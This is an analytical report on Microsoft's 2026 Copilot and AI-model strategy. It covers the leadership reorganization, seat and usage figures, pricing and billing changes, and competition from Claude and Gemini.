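OpenAI was the most important rival for the half of the announcement about models. Sophia and Babu treat it mainly as a partner that Microsoft relied on too heavily, but Suleyman's later account suggests that competition with OpenAI had been changing Microsoft's plans for at least a year.

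Rivals probably also made it more urgent for Microsoft to fix its internal faults. Employees have less reason to put up with two Copilots that behave differently when they can open Gemini or Claude in another tab. Competition is therefore a plausible background cause of the merger, though the separate teams and Jha's departure explain more of its form and date.

### Promotion or failure

Suleyman and Nadella presented the new job as the more important one. Nadella called progress on models "foundational to everything we build above it" and Suleyman "uniquely qualified" to lead it. SAMexpert reports that Suleyman told CNBC he was "genuinely thrilled" because most of the future value would come from models. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot leadership shake‑up signals a major shift* also describes the move positively, as a way for Microsoft to rely less on OpenAI.

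Siegler read the reorganization as "a pretty clear acknowledgement" that Suleyman's attempts to compete with ChatGPT and Gemini had failed. He had predicted at the start of the year that Microsoft would reboot its AI efforts, so he may have been quick to see his prediction come true. Warren also saw an admission of failure, but only of the attempt to give consumers and businesses separate kinds of Copilot. GeekWire described Suleyman's role as narrowing without calling it a failure.

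Consumer Copilot had few users, which supports Siegler's reading. So does the title of the 2024 announcement, which described Suleyman as joining Microsoft "to lead Copilot". The OpenAI contract explains why he could not work on the largest models before October 2025, but not why he gave up Copilot in March 2026. By then he had led the superintelligence team and consumer Copilot at the same time for four months.

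Andreou's promotion is the strongest evidence that Nadella did not think the consumer team's whole approach had failed. GeekWire reports that Andreou had been leading the consumer Copilot effort under Suleyman, and Nadella would hardly have put him in charge of the business version too if he thought that approach had failed. Suleyman also kept his title and his place on the Copilot leadership team, and Andreou still reported to him informally.

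The move can be seen as both a demotion and a promotion. Consumer Copilot had failed to win many users, but Microsoft also wanted its own models badly enough to give them a senior executive's full attention.

### What Microsoft meant by superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Suleyman (2025) used the word in roughly that sense when he announced his team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, but he promised systems that would mostly specialise in particular problems, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. His examples were a personal AI companion, medical diagnosis and clean energy. In medicine, he cited a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors.

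By April 2026 Suleyman's definition of superintelligence sounded much more like a sales target. He told Field that it was about whether models could deliver "product value for the millions of enterprises" that depend on Microsoft. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, replied in *The two wildest stories today in tech* that this would make mobile phones and Microsoft Word superintelligent. In June Suleyman returned to the usual meaning and told Decoder that a superintelligence would far exceed people at many tasks and discover new knowledge by itself.

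In his March memo, Suleyman promised "world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years". Microsoft would use them to develop versions tuned for businesses, improve its other products and make AI cheaper to run. He wrote that the plan for the necessary computing power was "locked", but he gave no budget, performance target or date for replacing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in Copilot.

On 2 April he set a nearer goal, which was to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). In March Microsoft had its own models for speech, images and smaller text tasks, but no large language model that could compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

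In June Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first flagship reasoning model, which Suleyman described as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 four months earlier, so Microsoft was about as far behind as his "tight second" strategy had allowed for. Microsoft had not yet deployed the model at scale, and Suleyman said OpenAI's models were still "powering the majority of what we do".

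## Copilot and Claude in offices from April to November 2026

Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot seats by the end of December 2025 and sold at least another 15 million in the next six months. Any companies that Gemini and Claude Cowork drew away from Copilot were too few to slow its sales. Microsoft disclosed less about whether employees used the new seats, and almost nothing about what customers paid for them.

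### Seat counts after January

Microsoft reported over 20 million paid Copilot seats on 29 April (Microsoft, 2026) and over 30 million on 29 July (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 28 October, gives no new total. When an analyst asked whether the company had disclosed one, Hood said it had not.

Microsoft did not update its January total of 450 million business seats either, and gave only yearly growth of 6%, 6% and 5%. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts the October total at 470 million. That fits the growth rate, since 5% more than the 446 million of a year earlier is 468 million. The April and July totals were presumably between 450 and 470 million.

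| Results call in 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Business seats | Copilot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15 million | over 450 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April | over 20 million | 450–470 million | about 4.3–4.4% |
| 29 July | over 30 million | 450–470 million | about 6.4–6.7% |
| 28 October | no new figure | about 470 million | about 6.4% if still 30 million |

Net of cancellations, Microsoft added about 5 million Copilot seats between January and March and about 10 million between April and June. By July, Copilot's share of business seats had doubled, but more than nine in ten still did not include it.

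The missing October figure is mild evidence that growth had slowed, because companies tend to publish numbers that make them look good. But Microsoft had published no seat count for more than two years before January, and by October it wanted investors to look at usage charges as well as seats. Nadella still announced large sales, including Volkswagen's plan to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

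### What drove the growth

Several likely causes came too late to explain the first 5 million seats. Microsoft made Agent Mode the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the second half of April. It began selling E7, the $99 bundle that includes Copilot, on 1 May. For January to March, Hood credited "strong execution and improving product quality" and also reported higher spending on Copilot advertising.

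Agent Mode could have helped Copilot from April onwards. Nadella said in July that user satisfaction had doubled over three quarters and that Copilot had become 25% faster in the latest quarter, but he did not publish the satisfaction score. Still, customers had complained about Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint the year before, so improvements there probably removed an obstacle to buying it.

The bundle probably accounts for a good part of the growth between April and June. Hundreds of large customers bought "millions" of E7 seats in the bundle's first two months, and the accounting and consulting firm EY alone gave it to 400,000 employees. If Microsoft counts the Copilot licence inside E7 as a paid Copilot seat, 2 million E7 seats sold to companies new to Copilot would make up a fifth of the quarter's additions. But some E7 buyers already had Copilot, so their move to E7 would not have added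 seats.

Very large purchases also mattered. In July Nadella named EY, NHS England (505,000 seats), KPMG (a workforce of more than 276,000), HSBC (200,000) and ten organisations that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. Together these come to about 2 million seats, which would be a fifth of the quarter's additions if they were all new and already counted. Accenture had over 740,000 seats by April.

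Several of these buyers, including Accenture, EY, KPMG, Infosys and Wipro, advise other companies on technology, so they have a commercial reason to know Copilot well. That makes their purchases a weaker guide to what an ordinary manufacturer or retailer would do. The number of large customers giving Copilot to most of their office workers grew by nearly 75% in the quarter, which is a better sign of wider adoption.

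Microsoft's announcement that Microsoft 365 prices would rise in July may also have helped, because it gave customers a reason to sign before the end of June. Hood reported unexpectedly high revenue that quarter from large, long-running Microsoft 365 contracts, and three months later she reported weak sales of the ordinary E3 suite. One would expect this pattern if customers had signed early, although Hood blamed the later weakness on Microsoft's own sales work.

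### Removing free Copilot Chat from Office

In April 2026 Microsoft also stopped offering Copilot Chat inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote to unlicensed employees of customers with 2,000 or more users, according to Echo Group's *Microsoft's 30 AI Gamble* (2026). This second-hand account quotes Forrester analysts calling the decision a "mystifying backtrack".

The criticism is understandable, because Microsoft had used free Copilot Chat to let employees try AI in the programs they already used. One IT administrator said their organisation had 2,000 licensed users and more than 50,000 who lost access. Licences for 50,000 people would cost $18 million a year at list price. An employer in that position might buy a few thousand more licences, or leave most of its staff to find another assistant.

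Microsoft had its own reasons to make the change. Serving free users took computing power, which reduced its margins. The change also meant that companies that had put off buying Copilot because the free version was good enough had to reconsider.

The timing fits the jump in seats between April and June, but there is no count of how many customers bought because of the change. Echo Group is wrong to treat the 3.3% share of paid seats as customers' response to losing the free version, because Microsoft reported the 15 million seats behind that percentage in January, three months before the withdrawal.

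### Whether employees used the new seats

Nadella said in April that weekly engagement with Copilot had reached the level of Outlook, and in July that it was on par with Outlook and Teams. He did not define engagement, but in July he called it an average. If Copilot users and Outlook users each opened their program four days a week, the averages would match even if Outlook had 15 times as many users.

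He also said that new customers reached "high usage" within days instead of months. Microsoft defines this as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. If it counts active users the way its Copilot Dashboard does, a single prompt in four weeks makes someone active. Employees often try a new tool in the first week, so fast growth by this measure is a poor sign of lasting use.

Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, had audited 35 billion Copilot interactions "to date" by April and over 50 billion by July, which means it audited about 15 billion from April to June. In January Nadella had presented 24 billion as one quarter's total, but it was more likely a running total, since otherwise only 11 billion of April's 35 billion would be left for all the other quarters combined. If so, interactions rose from roughly 11 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to 15 billion in the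 second, or by about 36%.

The average number of paid seats rose about 43% between the same two quarters, from roughly 17.5 million to 25 million, so interactions per seat were about flat or slightly down. But the records probably also include people without a licence, many of whom had just lost Copilot Chat in the Office programs, so use per paid seat may have risen. That would fit Nadella's statement that conversations per user nearly doubled over the year.

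Hood said in July that increased Copilot use had slightly lowered the profit margin in the office-software business. As in January, this is good evidence that total use was growing.

Microsoft said that by October, daily users of Copilot had risen nearly 50% in one quarter and more than fivefold in a year. If seats grew more slowly, a larger share of them was in use on a given day. But Nadella gave the figures just after describing Copilot as one product for businesses and consumers, and he did not say whether they included consumers. The figures are encouraging for Microsoft, but they don't show how many licence holders use Copilot every day.

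### Price and renewal

At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, twice the January figure. The real total was lower, but Microsoft's results contain only hints of by how much.

At $30 a month, 10 million extra seats would bring in $900 million a quarter, or 3.7% of the $24.5 billion that business customers paid for Microsoft 365 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if Microsoft had already recorded half of this revenue by June, the other half should have raised the growth rate by nearly two percentage points in the next quarter. But in July, Hood forecast growth of about 16%, the same as in the quarter just ended.

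The difference could be explained by discounts, customers who start paying in stages, a cautious forecast, or the cheaper seats for frontline workers and small firms that Hood mentioned. Growth measured the same way turned out to be 19%, but Hood attributed the extra to GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft by then counted in the same revenue line. The accounts therefore suggest that the new seats brought in less than the list price implies, but they don't show what a typical customer paid.

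Renewals are even harder to judge, because a company that bought seats on a one-year contract in May 2026 does not have to decide until May 2027 whether to keep them. The growth shows that more employers were willing to start paying for Copilot on a large scale, but it will take at least another year to learn whether they found it worth the money.

Law quotes Tracy Woo of Forrester, who was similarly cautious and said the July results "stop short of fully validating the company’s AI strategy". She was concerned about Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI for about 45% of its contracted future revenue and the cost of running the most advanced models, not about demand for Copilot. At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter, while Microsoft's capital expenditures from April to June were $41 billion.

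### Copilot Cowork, the combined app and charging by use

*Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026) reports that Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June. Microsoft added 10 million seats that quarter, but only two weeks of it remained after the release, so the finished product can hardly have caused many of those sales. The preview and the promise of an agent may have helped.

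Nadella said Microsoft added usage-based billing to Copilot Cowork in July, slightly later than CRN Asia had reported. By the end of that month, thousands of customers were paying for it. Employers still paid for each Copilot licence, but also bought credits that the agent used up as it worked. In March, Spataro had said customers wanted to pay per user.

The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% between July and September. Nadella expected IT departments to pay for the licences and other departments to pay for agents that do valuable work for them. Programmers had quickly accepted such charges after GitHub Copilot introduced them in June, but Hood expected office workers, who are less used to paying this way, to adapt more slowly.

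Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that from 1 December Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing for Copilot Business, the edition for small firms with up to 300 users, unless they opted out. The default limit was 4,000 credits per user per month. At that limit, a firm with 300 users could use up to 1.2 million credits a month. The firm's software supplier could change the limit or set it to zero.

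On 25 September Microsoft presented a combined Copilot app. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*, says it includes AI coding, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It was the single product for consumers and businesses that Nadella had wanted from the March reorganization. Responsibility was also more concentrated by October, when Lamanna was running Copilot engineering, Teams and Office, according to Parekh.

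Much of the app was not ready in September. At the Ignite conference on 17 November, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced what customers could now use:

- Home, which puts Copilot's chat and Copilot Cowork behind one text box, was generally available, as were the Office programs inside Copilot.
- Code, for building software, was due in the coming weeks.
- Autopilot, an agent that keeps working in the background, was starting to reach customers in the Frontier early-access programme.

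Home also makes it easier to spend credits. When an employee types a complex request, Copilot may recommend moving it from chat to Cowork. The licence fee covers chat, but Microsoft charges for Cowork by use, so accepting the recommendation may cost the employer money. That may be worthwhile if the agent saves an afternoon of work, but the employer needs to set spending limits before employees start accepting these recommendations.

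Microsoft also released plug-ins for sales, customer service, finance and legal teams. In January, Anthropic had released plug-ins for the same four kinds of work.

### Software sold per user

Microsoft's business seats kept growing through October, although investors had feared in February that agents would reduce how many seats companies needed. Hood said seats were growing among all types of customer. Most of the growth came from small firms and frontline workers, whose plans bring in less money per person.

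The slowdown from 6% to 5% was small, and Hood attributed part of it to weak sales of E3 and of products sold separately. Microsoft's salespeople were learning to sell E7, Copilot and usage-based services alongside the older suites. The effort to sell Copilot may therefore have reduced sales of ordinary seats, which is a different problem from customers replacing employees with agents.

Investors' fears are a better fit for Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales, customer service and finance, which competes with Salesforce. In April Hood said that renewals had weakened as customers split their spending between seats and usage charges. Sales growth then slowed from 17% to 12% after adjusting for exchange rates, partly because the year-earlier quarter was strong. In July she also said that deals for the customer-relations programs were taking longer to close.

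Microsoft was replacing some of the lost growth with charges for agents. Use of credits in its customer-service software quadrupled between the two quarters, again from an unpublished base. Analysts had expected agents to threaten seats first in areas such as routine customer service, so the increase gives some support to the February argument. There is no comparable sign in Word, Excel and Outlook.

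### Claude inside the Office programs

In November, Anthropic's new push into business applications "rattled Microsoft investors", according to Holmes. AI-related shares were falling generally that month, so concern about Claude cannot explain all of any drop in Microsoft's share price.

Microsoft's internal data were less alarming for the company. Holmes reports that they showed use of Anthropic's features for running Claude inside Office programs, for jobs such as sorting email, stalling relative to Copilot. Microsoft is well placed to measure use of its own programs, but it also benefits if investors believe that Claude is no threat, so the data should be treated with some caution even if they are accurate.

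The data cover only Claude inside Office, but Anthropic's main product for office work, Claude Cowork, does not need Office to be open. If an analyst asks Cowork to turn a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet, then opens the result in Excel to check it, Microsoft may record only that someone opened a file. The data also leave out people who use Claude in a browser and companies that use Google's programs instead of Microsoft's.

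Comparing Claude with Copilot also overlooks Copilot's use of Claude's models for some of its work. Microsoft presumably counts an employee who chooses an Anthropic model in Copilot as a Copilot user, although it pays Anthropic for the answer. Anthropic's income from Office could therefore keep growing even if use of its own Claude product there stalled.

Microsoft's investment in Anthropic gave it another reason to be relaxed about the company's success. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment between April and June, which exceeds the revenue that 30 million Copilot seats would bring in over a quarter at list price. The gain was not regular income, but it would have softened the loss of some Copilot customers to Claude.

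Holmes's report came about a week after investors reacted to Anthropic's push, too soon for the data to show much of the push's effect. Claude was struggling to displace Copilot in the programs where Microsoft has the greatest advantage, but it may have been taking over work done elsewhere.

### What company buyers planned

In July 2026, Morning Consult surveyed US managers who influence business decisions, including 500 at companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees and 500 at companies with 5,000 or more. Managers in both groups named Copilot more often than any other assistant as approved or in use somewhere in their organisation, but Gemini led across companies of all sizes combined.

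| Approved or in use | 1,000–4,999 employees | 5,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 82% | 73% |
| Google's Gemini | 74% | 47% |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 72% | 44% |
| Anthropic's Claude | not given | 20% |

The survey counts a company whether one team or everyone uses the assistant, so it measures how many companies each supplier has reached. Claude was still far behind Copilot at the largest companies. Gemini was much closer to Copilot at the smaller ones, where the 8-point gap is not far outside the survey's margin of error.

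Google's claim to nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 might suggest a higher figure for Gemini at the largest companies than the survey found. Both can be right, because the survey covers many companies outside the Fortune 100 and a manager may not know about a trial in another department. Google's last count of paid Gemini Enterprise seats, over 8 million in February, is too old to compare with Copilot's 30 million.

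Among buyers at the largest companies, 36% said they might replace a main AI platform within a year, as did 49% at the smaller ones. They were not asked which platform. At the largest companies, 56% expected to approve more platforms and 47% expected to cut down to fewer, so some must have thought both were likely.

Large companies' past behaviour suggests that they would more often add Claude and Gemini alongside Copilot than replace it. Over the previous year, 44% of the largest companies had added a platform and only 5% had reduced the number they used. Among those that had changed their arrangements, 49% gave better quality as a major reason and 22% gave lower cost. Bundling may help Microsoft get Copilot into a company, but buyers who act on those priorities will keep paying for it only if it does the work as well as its rivals.
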